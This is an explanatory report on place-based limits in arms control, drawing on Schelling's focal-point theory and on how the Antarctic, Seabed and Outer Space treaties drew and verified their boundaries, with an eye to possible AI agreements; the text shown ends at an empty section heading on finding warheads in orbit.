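# Place as a boundary in arms control, and whether AI agreements have an equivalent

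## What is a place-based limit on weapons, and why would rivals agree on one?

In arms control, states that are often enemies agree to limit the weapons they build, keep, test or use. Each agreement covers particular objects, acts, amounts or places. A place-based limit forbids a weapon or military activity inside a defined area or environment but does not restrict it elsewhere. During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other states accepted such limits for Antarctica, the atmosphere, outer space and the seabed. All four agreements remain in force.

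People who want states to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to study these treaties, because an AI agreement would also have to define what it covers, and AI has no obvious location. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) asks more broadly whether the way the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war holds lessons for the United States and China as they compete over new technologies.

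Place is only one way to set a scope. Treaties have also used objects, amounts, capabilities and uses:

- Place: the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 forbids military bases anywhere in Antarctica.
- Object: the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids anti-personnel mines, wherever they are.
- Amount: the New START treaty of 2010 held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each.
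- Capability: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated the two superpowers' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
- Use: the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of poison gas in war but not the possession of it.

Real treaties mix these kinds of limits. The 1987 missile treaty defined the missiles it covered by their capability, and the 1963 nuclear test ban forbids an act in certain environments. Limits on amount and capability usually need a threshold, which is a limit set at a chosen point on a continuous scale. For example, a 1974 treaty allowed underground nuclear tests with a yield, or energy release, equivalent to up to 150 kilotons of TNT. Such a number is often a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the parties care about. Negotiators could have chosen 140 or 200 kilotons instead, whereas a place-based limit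 can use a boundary that already exists, such as the surface of the sea.

The main place-based treaties of the Cold War are these:

| Treaty | Signature | Entry into force | Area | What it forbids there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | 1961 | Everything south of 60° South | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests; nuclear explosions |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 1963 | The atmosphere, outer space and under water | Nuclear explosions |
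| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 1967 | Earth orbit, the Moon and other celestial bodies | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction; military bases on celestial bodies |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | 1972 | The ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | Placing nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction |

Groups of states have also declared whole regions free of nuclear weapons, beginning with Latin America in 1967.

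### Why enemies have something to agree about

The best-known account of how rivals settle on such lines is Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling, an American economist, had spent five years in the US foreign aid bureaus, working largely on negotiations, and he traced the book to that experience in a 2005 interview with Steelman, *Thomas Schelling*. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, judged the book a classic of social theory and a basic influence on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

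*The Strategy of Conflict* starts from the idea that enemies nearly always share some interests. Only a war of complete extermination sets two sides wholly against each other. In any other conflict, some outcomes are worse for both sides than others, and both gain by avoiding them. In a later preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, who had served in Britain's post-war Labour government and was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey had always known that enemies could have common interests, but until he read Schelling's book he had thought these were separable from the conflict, and it had not occurred to him that both could belong to a single structure.

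In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that military technology, including nuclear weapons, might itself cause a war that neither superpower wanted. Gavin writes that this thinking arguably provided the intellectual basis for the 1972 agreements that limited missile defences and long-range missiles. Gavin also notes that it fits awkwardly with Schelling's other work from the same years, in which Schelling advised Washington on how to exploit nuclear risk and coerce Moscow.

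Two rival states may both prefer some limit to none and still disagree about where to draw it, since each wants it to constrain the other more. Many possible lines might leave both better off, so they need some way to settle on one.

### Focal points and the river

Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that rivals settle on because it stands out to both and each knows that it does. He tested the idea on small, informal samples of people who could not talk to one another. In one game, two players each wrote down a claim to part of $100, and neither got anything if the claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six of 40 people claimed exactly $50. In another, both players won money if they named the same side of a coin, but heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, while tails reversed the prizes. Sixteen of the 22 first players chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 second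 players. Those 15 settled for the smaller prize because they could not count on their partners to choose tails.

The game closest to arms control used a map. Two commanders each wanted to occupy as much ground as possible without a fight, which would hurt both sides. Without communicating, each had to draw the line his troops would take up. They avoided a fight only if their lines coincided or very nearly did. The troops would clash if the lines overlapped, and also if they left an appreciable gap, because that position counted as unstable.

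Of the 43 people who played, 28 drew their line exactly along the river, 14 of the 22 on one side and 14 of the 21 on the other. The remaining 15 drew 14 different lines. Schelling found that 55 of the 56 possible pairings between the eight on one side and the seven on the other ended in a clash.

Anyone who chose a line other than the river, then, had almost no chance of matching the other side. But the same figures show that a landmark is often not enough when people cannot talk. If every player on one side were paired with every player on the other, including those who chose the river, the lines would match in 197 of 462 cases, about 43 per cent, so most pairs of commanders would still have fought. Two governments with a great deal to lose would want better odds, which is a reason to write the line down in a treaty.

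Schelling thought the river was a better choice than a road because the map had only one river. Having several roads let a player look for a fairer division of the ground, but a player who settled on "a road" still had to guess which one. Another of his maps had one house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads. Being the only one of its kind seems to matter more than what kind of feature it is.

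Rivers form 23 per cent of international borders, according to an analysis reported by NASA. The figure is weak evidence for focal points, because a river is also easier to defend and harder to cross by mistake. Schelling accepted that rivers are convenient, but thought their power to bring about agreement often mattered more.

The boundary can be an arbitrary line rather than a natural feature. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), long extracts of which are reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling remarks that lines of latitude are only lines on a map, but they are on everybody's map, so they will serve when the parties need an arbitrary line. The thirty-eighth parallel served this purpose in Korea. The Antarctic Treaty also takes its boundary from a parallel, sixty degrees south, rather than from the coast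 or the ice. That latitude is physically as arbitrary as 150 kilotons, but it has the advantage that both sides used the same grid before they had anything to negotiate about.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling thought that limits on weapons follow the same logic as limits on territory. The main European powers did not use poison gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. The Geneva Protocol forbade it, but in the extracts that Isegoria reprints, Schelling doubts that the Protocol explains much of this restraint. The Protocol gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose to, with retaliation as the only penalty.

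The two sides could have followed a different rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Schelling granted that some of these rules might have made sense, and that many would have been more impartial in their effect on the war. But "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, and each government would have had to guess which version the other had in mind. A wrong guess on the first attempt might have ended all restraint, while "no gas" required no guessing. A focal point can therefore be unfair, or needlessly inconvenient to both sides, and still be the only limit they can agree on.

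He made the same argument about nuclear weapons, in passages that also appear in Isegoria. If an army may use ten, there is no obvious reason to stop before eleven, and if it may bomb airfields, there is no obvious reason to spare bridges. Nobody would expect enemies to respect a weight limit on ordinary bombs, whether at one ton or at ten. Yet everybody recognises a difference between a one-kiloton nuclear bomb and the same explosive force delivered as TNT in a single raid. The nuclear blast may be no larger, but each side expects the other to interpret it differently.

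Schelling's own advice sometimes ran against this. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 he wrote a memo for President Kennedy, which Gavin discusses, on using nuclear weapons to signal resolve. He argued that the number exploded would matter less than the risk they conveyed. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that three weapons would bring six in reply, six would bring twelve, and at some point one side would decide to strike first in earnest. Nitze thought little of Schelling's theorising, but his complaint that there is no obvious place to stop between one weapon and a thousand is very close to Schelling's case against "some gas".

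### Four tests for a line

The four tests below are this report's synthesis of Schelling's examples. He did not turn his observations into a checklist for treaties. The tests can apply to a numerical limit or a rule about use as well as to a line on a map.

1. Both sides can name the line without a long definition. In one of the games in Schelling, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax bill of $25, and 12 of 16 players split it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most players fell back on equal shares. The extra information had drowned the signal. He noted that a bargainer who dislikes the obvious outcome can do this on purpose, by finding several definitions for every term.

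2. Every case falls clearly on one side. The strait between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland made a stable line, in Schelling's account, because an island is a single unit. Had either side held a piece of the other's shore, the next small advance would have been a matter of degree. American help to the French in Indochina had a similarly clean edge for a time: the United States sent equipment and no people.

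3. Outsiders can see a crossing. Troops who ford a river give themselves away, but a state that breaks a treaty in peacetime will usually try to hide it. The other parties can look for a breach by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other monitoring, used without entering the other side's territory. Or they can rely on on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where compliance is in question.

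4. The line keeps its meaning as technology changes. Focal points depend on who the people are and when they live. In the 1950s Schelling asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York, and a large share of them, many of them students, named the information desk at Grand Central Station, because students then came into the city by train to meet their dates. By 2005, he told Steelman, students almost never gave that answer. Nothing had happened to the desk.

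The requirements that a limit have a short name and clear cases come almost directly from Schelling. The requirements of visibility and durability go further than he did, since the commanders in his example could watch each other and needed their line for only one campaign. He did see that practice can strengthen or weaken a line. In the extracts in Isegoria, he argues that the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea set the precedent for later restraint. He adds that a government that wanted to be free to use them in future would have had a strong case for using them there without any military need, simply to make them seem ordinary.

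A line can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. A parallel of latitude, for example, puts every spot on Earth on one side or the other, but a soldier standing on it can't see it. The tests also measure only how clear a limit is, not whether either side wants to cross it.

### Does this apply to a treaty with fine print?

Schelling wrote mainly about tacit bargaining, in which the parties can talk little or not at all and have to read each other's conduct. Treaty negotiators can talk for years, and with lawyers and annexes they could define "some gas" in detail. Schelling conceded part of this. In the extracts in Isegoria, he writes that negotiators with ample time and legal resources could run a line across Korea almost anywhere and in any shape, whereas tacit bargaining leaves little room for fine print.

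His reply, already in the 1960 book, is that people who talk still need somewhere to stop. If each side would rather concede a little than go home with nothing, and each knows this about the other, then almost any position is open to pressure. Talks can end only at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. Schelling observed that a negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, while one who comes down to 49 looks as if he will keep conceding. The argument for stopping at a conspicuous point may be no better than "If not here, where?", but the negotiator at 49 has no equivalent argument for stopping there.

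He supported this with examples. Negotiators considered many formulas for contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, and settled on a flat one per cent of gross national product. Oil-royalty agreements across the Middle East converged on fifty-fifty within a few years. He still held the view in 2005, when he told Steelman that overt negotiations also need something to bring the parties to a common expectation. The UNRRA and oil cases show that focal points still matter when the parties can talk. They give less support to the claim that place is special, because one per cent and fifty-fifty are numbers. A round number can evidently stand out, but there are usually several to choose from, as there were several roads on the map.

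Laboratory evidence since then has been less favourable to Schelling. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews several decades of it. People find a focal point easily when they do not mind which option they end up with, and much less easily when they do. In one experiment, players had to match each other's choice of X or Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, enough for two random players to match 64 per cent of the time. The experimenters then made one match worth $5.10 to the first player and $5 to the second, and the other match the reverse. The match rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected if the players had chosen by tossing coins.

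A second experiment in the review looks more like a division of territory. Two players claimed discs on a nine-by-nine grid, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. With discs worth 6 and 5, players earned about 65 per cent of the available money when one disc lay close to each player's base, against 49 per cent when the layout gave no such hint. With discs worth 10 and 1, the hint made almost no difference (37 per cent against 35). In another version, players could see each other's claims and revise them for 90 seconds. They first made sure that no money went to waste, then made the shares as equal as they could. Closeness affected only who got the larger share when several divisions were equally good. Isoni and colleagues conclude that such cues may have only second-order effects in explicit bargaining, contrary to what Schelling supposed.

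Players divide a small sum once, while governments must live with a treaty for decades, so these effects probably differ in size between the two, though they may well run in the same direction. A conspicuous line can settle the choice between limits that two states value about equally, but it is much less likely to make either state give up something it badly wants.

Clear lines in a written treaty also matter after it is signed, because no court can force a nuclear power to comply. Each government watches the other, judges whether it has committed a breach, and decides how to respond, which is tacit bargaining again. Schelling saw the wartime Geneva conventions on prisoners and hospitals this way. In a passage that Isegoria reprints, he says that states kept to them voluntarily, and mostly on condition that the enemy did too. A forty-page definition may satisfy the lawyers on both sides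 but be of little help to an official who must judge from one satellite photograph whether the other side has broken the rule.

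## How did the Antarctic and seabed treaties mark their areas and check them?

The Antarctic Treaty has fourteen short articles and defines its area in one sentence. In the British government's edition, FCDO's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), Article VI applies the treaty to everything south of 60° South, including all ice shelves. Twelve states signed it, including both superpowers and all seven countries that claimed parts of the continent.

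The sixtieth parallel south runs through open ocean all the way round the globe, so no station or airfield straddles it. The negotiators could have chosen a physical boundary instead, such as the coast or the Antarctic Convergence, where cold polar water meets warmer water from the north. The coast was a poor candidate because floating ice shelves hide much of it, and their edges advance and break off. States did adopt the Convergence in a 1980 convention on the region's marine life, but to make it usable they wrote it down as a list of coordinates, which a parallel of latitude does not need.

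The four tests for a line are a short name, clear cases, visible crossings and a meaning that lasts. The line at 60° South easily passes the first. It also passes the second, as long as the only question is where something is.

But Article VI also says that nothing in the treaty affects any state's rights on the high seas within the area, and most of the area outside the continent is sea. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, points out that the law of the sea allows ships carrying nuclear weapons to pass through. A nuclear-armed submarine may therefore legally cruise south of 60° along a coast where its owner may not build a military base. For navies, the most important boundary is closer to the edge of the ice than to 60° south.

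The treaty also leaves open who owns the land. Article IV freezes existing claims and forbids new ones while the treaty is in force. William Muntean, a former State Department official who led an American inspection in 2020, writes in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (2024) that the claimant states insisted on the military and nuclear bans because they were giving up the chance to enforce their claims. They wanted to make sure no one could threaten them from land they could not control.

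### A ban that turns on purpose

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and forbids any military measures, such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article V forbids nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica.

The ban on explosions makes no exception for peaceful ones, which was a real concession in the 1950s. According to Musto's earlier article *Cold Calculations* (2018), no country opposed an atom-free Antarctica more than the United States, which wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions for scientific exploration. Argentina's delegation did the most to remove that option. If the United States had prevailed, inspectors would have had to judge the purpose of each blast. A ban on all nuclear explosions avoids that question, much as "no gas" did in Schelling's account of the Second World War.

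The rule for soldiers is less clear-cut. Article I allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose, because several countries depended on their armed forces to get people and supplies to the ice, as they still do. Australia's 2020 inspection programme used an air force transport plane. A colonel or a military aircraft at a station therefore does not prove a violation, and an inspector has to ask what they are there for.

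To make up for this, Article VII requires each party to tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it means to bring. Bringing a soldier without declaring him would therefore be a breach, whatever he was doing there. In practice, states have neglected this duty. CSIS reports that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 states with decision-making rights had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no party, with or without those rights, reports on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires all of them to. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the parties urged one another at their May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima to redouble their efforts to use the shared reporting system.

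This gap makes accusations hard to settle. In 2026 Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the US administration believed China had undeclared military personnel at Antarctic bases. He offered no evidence. If every government filed complete lists, an inspector could compare the people at a station with the names listed.

### Anywhere, at any time

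The right to inspect is the most far-reaching part of the treaty. Any state with decision-making rights, which newer members earn by doing substantial research in Antarctica, may appoint observers. These observers have complete access at any time to every area, station, installation and piece of equipment. They may inspect ships and aircraft only where these load or unload. Governments may also observe any part of the continent from the air. An inspecting state does not have to give a reason.

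Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, call this a breakthrough because the Soviet Union persistently resisted inspection of its national facilities elsewhere. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the inspections would provide practical experience, and the United States hoped they would ease later treaties on nuclear testing and surprise attack. It also insisted on the right to inspect alone, after difficulties with multinational inspections during the Korean War.

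New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at two stations belonging to its ally, the United States. The United States inspected Soviet stations, among others, in 1964. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, reminded his inspectors that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there. The United States published its findings and has continued to do so.

The number of inspections since then depends on how they are counted. According to CSIS, the treaty's secretariat counted 60 up to February 2020. Australia carried out another in December 2023 and the United States one in January 2026, which makes at least 62. *The utility of inspections*, a study held by the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, gives 386 since 1962, apparently because it counts each site separately. The difference is plausible, since Britain alone visited 138 sites in eight inspections. The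 American total is also uncertain. CSIS puts it at 17 by 2020, while Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, calls the January 2026 inspection the sixteenth.

The 2020 American visit shows what an inspection involves. In December 2019 the United States gave the other parties the inspectors' names but not their destinations. The team included specialists in security, science and the environment. It notified the South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations about 36 hours before reaching the first one. All three gave the inspectors full access, including the Chinese station, which was still under construction on Inexpressible Island. The inspectors found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, and no violation of the rules on peaceful use. They found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, which the treaty permits. Australia inspected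 the same Chinese station that season, along with five others, and the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* reported a high level of compliance, including with the ban on militarisation.

These are good results, but inspectors reach few places. In 2020, 30 countries ran 76 stations. Press and McGee write that distance, weather and cost leave many facilities rarely inspected and some never inspected. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*, Russia's Molodezhnaya station had no inspection on the ground from 1983 to 2020, and France's Dumont d'Urville station had none from 1995 to 2023. Claimant states mostly inspect the sector they claim. Inspectors also usually give some warning for safety, which would give a host time to hide something small but hardly something as large as a runway.

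Hosts do not always cooperate, either. GMF's *Polar Apposites* recounts that in 2018 the Russians blocked a Norwegian team from inspecting the runways at their Novolazarevskaya base. The treaty does not provide for punishing a refusal. But because the right of access has no exceptions on land, any government can recognise a refusal as a breach, even if nobody learns what was on the runway. If the right had exempted protected areas or required inspectors to show cause, the Russians could have argued that their refusal was allowed.

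### Stations with two uses

The strain on the Antarctic Treaty today comes mostly from equipment that countries can operate openly. A satellite ground station can download climate data and also help to position a reconnaissance satellite. Axios' *Antarctic ambitions are reshaping critical science at the pole* (2024) notes that such stations are acceptable under the treaty because they also support research.

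China attracts most of the suspicion. It opened its fifth station, Qinling, in February 2024, at the site on Inexpressible Island that the Americans and Australians had inspected. The Soufan Center (2026), a research group, reports an assessment that the other four can act as reference stations for BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. (A reference station is a receiver at a precisely known position, used to correct a navigation network's signals.) It also cites a 2023 warning from CSIS that Qinling's ground station might collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand, and data on rockets launched there. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from a Polish government-funded institute, also describes Chinese research facilities as important to the rivalry with the United States in space.

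Others doubt that the stations are very useful for this. The Lowy Institute's *What are China's long-term Antarctic ambitions* cites the analyst Claire Young, who argues that Qinling is too far away to monitor Australian and New Zealand communications effectively. China could do so more easily from neighbouring states or from its artificial islands in the South China Sea. China's embassy in Washington told Axios that China built and runs the station in full compliance with international rules.

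Even if Young is right, the legal difficulty remains. An inspector can photograph an antenna but cannot see who uses the data, and the same receiver can make positioning more accurate for both a research ship and a missile. Other navigation systems have equipment there too, and CSIS recommends that Washington review what it knows about the Antarctic infrastructure of the American, Russian, Chinese and European systems. No navigation satellite was in orbit when the negotiators signed the treaty in 1959. The parallel still marks the same area, but the distinction between military and scientific work has become harder to apply, so the treaty does worse on the test of durability than its fixed boundary would suggest.

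Inspections under the Antarctic Treaty still take place. In January 2026, American officials made a surprise inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills. Muntean takes this as a sign that Washington wants to address its security worries within the treaty. The treaty parties meeting in Hiroshima welcomed the inspection report.

### Antarctica as a precedent

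Officials disagreed from the start about whether the treaty should influence anything beyond Antarctica. In Musto's history, the Eisenhower administration liked the continent's isolation because it seemed to keep Antarctic arms control separate from general disarmament talks. The US Defense Department did not want the treaty to set a precedent for outer space. But South Africa's delegation praised the treaty's potential to free the rest of the world from the threat of war, and Argentina's celebrated new principles in the nuclear field. Phleger came to agree with them. He told Congress that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space, and that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected verified arms control in Antarctica while demanding it elsewhere.

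The Antarctic Treaty became a precedent, against the Defense Department's wishes. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty repeats its ban on military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests almost word for word. American and Soviet officials also cited Antarctica when they negotiated over the seabed.

Later negotiators adopted the Antarctic Treaty's wording more readily than its right to inspect. The United States wanted unrestricted inspection in space as well, but the Soviet Union insisted on reciprocal visits arranged in advance, and prevailed. On the seabed, the Soviet Union asked for full demilitarisation on the Antarctic model, and the United States refused. Each government invoked Antarctica for the parts it wanted. Latin American diplomats, who were negotiating a nuclear-free zone for a populated region, dismissed the Antarctic Treaty as one for a land "of eternal snow".

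Press and McGee argue that Soviet acceptance of inspection in Antarctica prepared the way for the intrusive checks in the 1987 missile treaty and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. It may have helped, but the missile treaty came 28 years after the Antarctic Treaty, and for most of that time Moscow kept refusing comparable inspections at home. Musto's evidence supports a smaller claim, that the Antarctic Treaty gave later negotiators tested language and an example to point to.

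### Bargaining over the ocean floor

By the late 1960s, advances in oceanography had raised the prospect of missile launchers on the ocean floor. In March 1969 President Nixon told the American delegation in Geneva to seek an agreement that would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start."

According to the official American account in FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Soviet draft of 18 March 1969 would have banned all military uses of the seabed beyond twelve miles from the coast. The American draft of 22 May would have banned only nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, but beyond three miles. The final treaty combined the American ban with the Soviet twelve-mile limit.

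The United States argued publicly that nobody could verify a ban on every military object in the ocean. It said a ban on nuclear installations could be checked, because they would be large and elaborate, would take a lot of conspicuous work to build, and would not be worth the risk of discovery unless a state built several. The United States also opposed the Soviet draft because it would have had to give up its fixed listening systems on the ocean floor, which tracked submarines and which it regarded as essential to its defence.

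The verification argument is reasonable, because listening devices, mines and cables are smaller and more numerous than missile silos. But it also favored the outcome that served American interests, and the Americans had demanded inspection of everything in Antarctica, where they had no comparable system to protect. Schelling's idea of focal points may also help explain why the narrower ban could succeed. Both governments already saw nuclear weapons as a separate category, so "no nuclear weapons on the seabed" needed little explanation, whereas "no military uses" would have needed a ruling on every sensor and every cable that carried naval messages.

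### Twelve miles, with exceptions

Like 60° South, the twelve-mile line followed no natural boundary. Governments disagreed about how far their territorial waters extended, and some claimed 200 miles. The negotiators took their line from a 1958 convention, which had set twelve miles as the outer limit of the zone where coastal states could enforce customs and similar laws. Under Article IV, in the text at NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), nothing in the treaty supports or weakens any state's claims to the sea. A state could therefore accept the line for nuclear weapons without accepting it as a limit on its fishing rights.

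Some states did not trust the seabed treaty's terms. The UN General Assembly approved the draft in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with Peru and El Salvador voting against and Ecuador and France abstaining. Peru, El Salvador and Ecuador all claimed waters out to 200 miles from their coasts.

The exceptions make the area more complicated than the number suggests:

- Beyond twelve miles, no party may place the forbidden weapons on or under the seabed.
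- Within twelve miles, the ban does not bind the coastal state, which may place nuclear weapons off its own shore.
- Other states may not do so within twelve miles, except that the ban does not apply at all to the seabed beneath the coastal state's territorial waters. There, a coastal state could let an ally install weapons.

Under the last two rules, a country with a three-mile territorial sea in 1971 had a nine-mile band beyond it where it could place nuclear weapons but its allies could not. Most countries have since extended their territorial waters to twelve miles, so the band has largely disappeared. The seabed treaty's limit is harder to picture than 60° South because it follows every coastline. To know which side of it he is on, a captain needs a chart showing where each state measures from.

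### What counts as on the seabed

Parties to the seabed treaty undertake not to "emplant or emplace" the weapons on the ocean floor or in the ground beneath it. The ban also covers structures and launchers specifically designed to store, test or use them. The treaty does not mention submarines, but they move through the water and so are not emplaced. That reading left American and Soviet missile submarines unrestricted, and neither government would have signed a treaty that restricted them.

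A submarine can also settle on the bottom, and the text does not cover that case. American negotiators held that a vessel able to navigate still counted as a ship when it rested or anchored on the seabed. On that view, the treaty's ban depends on the kind of object as well as its position. If two identical warheads lay side by side on the seabed, one inside a resting submarine and the other in a fixed container, only the second would break the rule.

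The phrase "specifically designed" is also hard to verify. An offshore platform that could hold a missile is legal unless it was built for that purpose, and a camera outside cannot show what the designers intended. The seabed line separates legal from illegal clearly for the large fixed installations that worried governments in 1969, but less clearly for anything mobile or built for more than one use.

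### Looking without touching

Article III of the Seabed Treaty lets each party observe what others do on the seabed beyond twelve miles, as long as it does not interfere. A party that still has reasonable doubts must consult the state responsible. If the doubts persist, it notifies the other parties, and those concerned cooperate on any further steps they agree to, which may include inspection. As a last resort, a party can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where each of the main nuclear powers has a veto.

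The rule is somewhat stronger for an object with no known owner. The state that found it must first ask other governments whose it is. If nobody can identify the owner, that state may inspect the object, but must invite the countries of the region to take part.

Inspectors in Antarctica may enter any station, while those checking a seabed installation may only observe it unless the owner agrees to more. The Soviet Union had proposed opening all seabed installations to inspection on a reciprocal basis, as on the Moon. The United States objected that the seabed, unlike the Moon, was subject to many national claims and already had many kinds of work in progress. Small states complained that they had no way to observe the deep ocean floor. The treaty lets them ask another state or the United Nations for help, which in 1971 meant relying on a handful of navies.

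Review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 all judged the Seabed Treaty effective. Their conclusions are some evidence of compliance, since any government with evidence of a breach could have presented it there, but most of the governments attending could not have gathered such evidence themselves.

The United States argued that violations would be easy to detect because a nuclear weapon on the seabed would need a large installation. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The treaty does not apply to Poseidon while it travels through the water. If a crew left such a weapon on the seabed for months to await a signal, it would not need a large installation, and a lawyer could call it either an emplaced weapon or a resting vessel.

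Conventional seabed systems raise no such question, because the treaty does not restrict them. Britain's Atlantic Bastion programme, announced in 2025, is to combine underwater sensors with crewed and uncrewed vessels to find Russian submarines. It descends from the listening systems that the United States refused to give up in 1969.

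## Is outer space a clear boundary?

The Outer Space Treaty has seventeen articles, but only Article IV limits weapons. Article IV sets one rule for all of space and a stricter one for the Moon and other celestial bodies.

The general rule concerns nuclear weapons and "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". Parties undertake not to:

- place objects carrying such weapons in orbit around the Earth;
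- install them on celestial bodies;
- station them in space in any other manner, which would cover a weapon circling the Sun, for example.

The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, most people take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The missing definition has mattered little, because the main disputes have been about nuclear weapons.

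The stricter rule reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon there. As in Antarctica, military personnel may take part in research.

Article IV does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. A state may put a satellite armed with a conventional missile into Earth orbit, but may not test the same missile on the Moon. The Arms Control Association notes that some analysts read the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because the drafters applied the phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" only to celestial bodies.

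### No altitude in the text

The treaty does not say where space begins, and governments have never agreed on a boundary. The international federation that keeps aviation records puts it at 100 kilometres, while the US armed forces award astronaut wings at 50 miles, or about 80 kilometres.

The weapons ban works without defining the altitude where space begins because it depends on whether an object is in orbit. To stay in a low orbit, a satellite must travel at nearly eight kilometres a second, and much below 150 kilometres the air soon drags it down. Radar can measure both speed and height, so whether something is in orbit is rarely in doubt.

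A fixed altitude would have made agreement harder. A long-range ballistic missile can climb to about 1,200 kilometres before it falls on its target about half an hour after launch, so a ban on nuclear weapons above 100 kilometres would have outlawed the use of missiles that both superpowers relied on. Article IV does not cover those missiles because they only pass through space, much as submarines only pass over the seabed.

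The Soviet Union was already developing a weapon that fell between the two cases. On 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the treaty entered into force, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviets appeared to be testing a fractional orbital bombardment system. Its rocket would put a nuclear warhead into a low orbit, and a braking engine would bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. The warhead could therefore approach the United States from the south, while most American warning radars faced north.

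Such a warhead moves just like a satellite until its braking engine fires. McNamara nevertheless said that the system did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. Article IV does not mention a complete orbit, so he could have argued the opposite. It was harder to argue that the tests broke the treaty, since there was no sign that they carried live warheads.

The Soviet Union deployed 18 of these missiles from 1969. The SALT II treaty of 1979 closed the gap by banning fractional orbital missiles by name. The treaty never entered into force, but the Soviet Union had retired the system by 1983. In 2021, according to American officials, China sent a hypersonic glide vehicle most of the way round the globe, which raised the question again.

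### Visits to the Moon, but not to satellites

In early 1957, before there were any satellites, the United States proposed international checks on tests of space objects, according to the U.S. Department of State's account of the treaty. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and about to launch Sputnik, refused. In 1960, President Eisenhower proposed applying the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. The Soviet Union would not agree unless the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles.

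Moscow dropped that condition in 1963, after the two sides signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. That October the UN General Assembly unanimously called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. The United States supported the resolution despite its lack of verification provisions, because American officials judged that their tracking systems could detect launches and devices in orbit. They were probably right, but tracking radar can detect a satellite without showing whether it carries a warhead.

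There were other reasons to leave inspection out. There was then no apparent way to examine a satellite in orbit (Huber, 2026, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*), and inspecting one on the ground would have exposed both superpowers' secret reconnaissance programmes.

Musto recounts that when the two governments negotiated the treaty itself in 1966, the Soviet Union cited safety in resisting the American request for Antarctic-style inspection. One delegate in the UN negotiating record wanted the parties to agree on the dates of visits in advance and to allow visits only if they were reciprocal.

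Article XII ended up close to this. It opens all stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to other parties' representatives on a reciprocal basis, after "reasonable advance notice" to allow for consultations about safety. Musto describes the visits as pre-approved, but the text requires consultation with the host and does not expressly give it a veto. Nobody has built a station on the Moon yet, so the provision has never been tested there.

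The right to visit does not extend to satellites, so a government that suspects one of carrying a bomb is not entitled to examine it. Under the treaty, parties need only consider requests to observe the flight of space objects, and report on their activities as far as is "feasible and practicable".

### How to find a warhead in orbit

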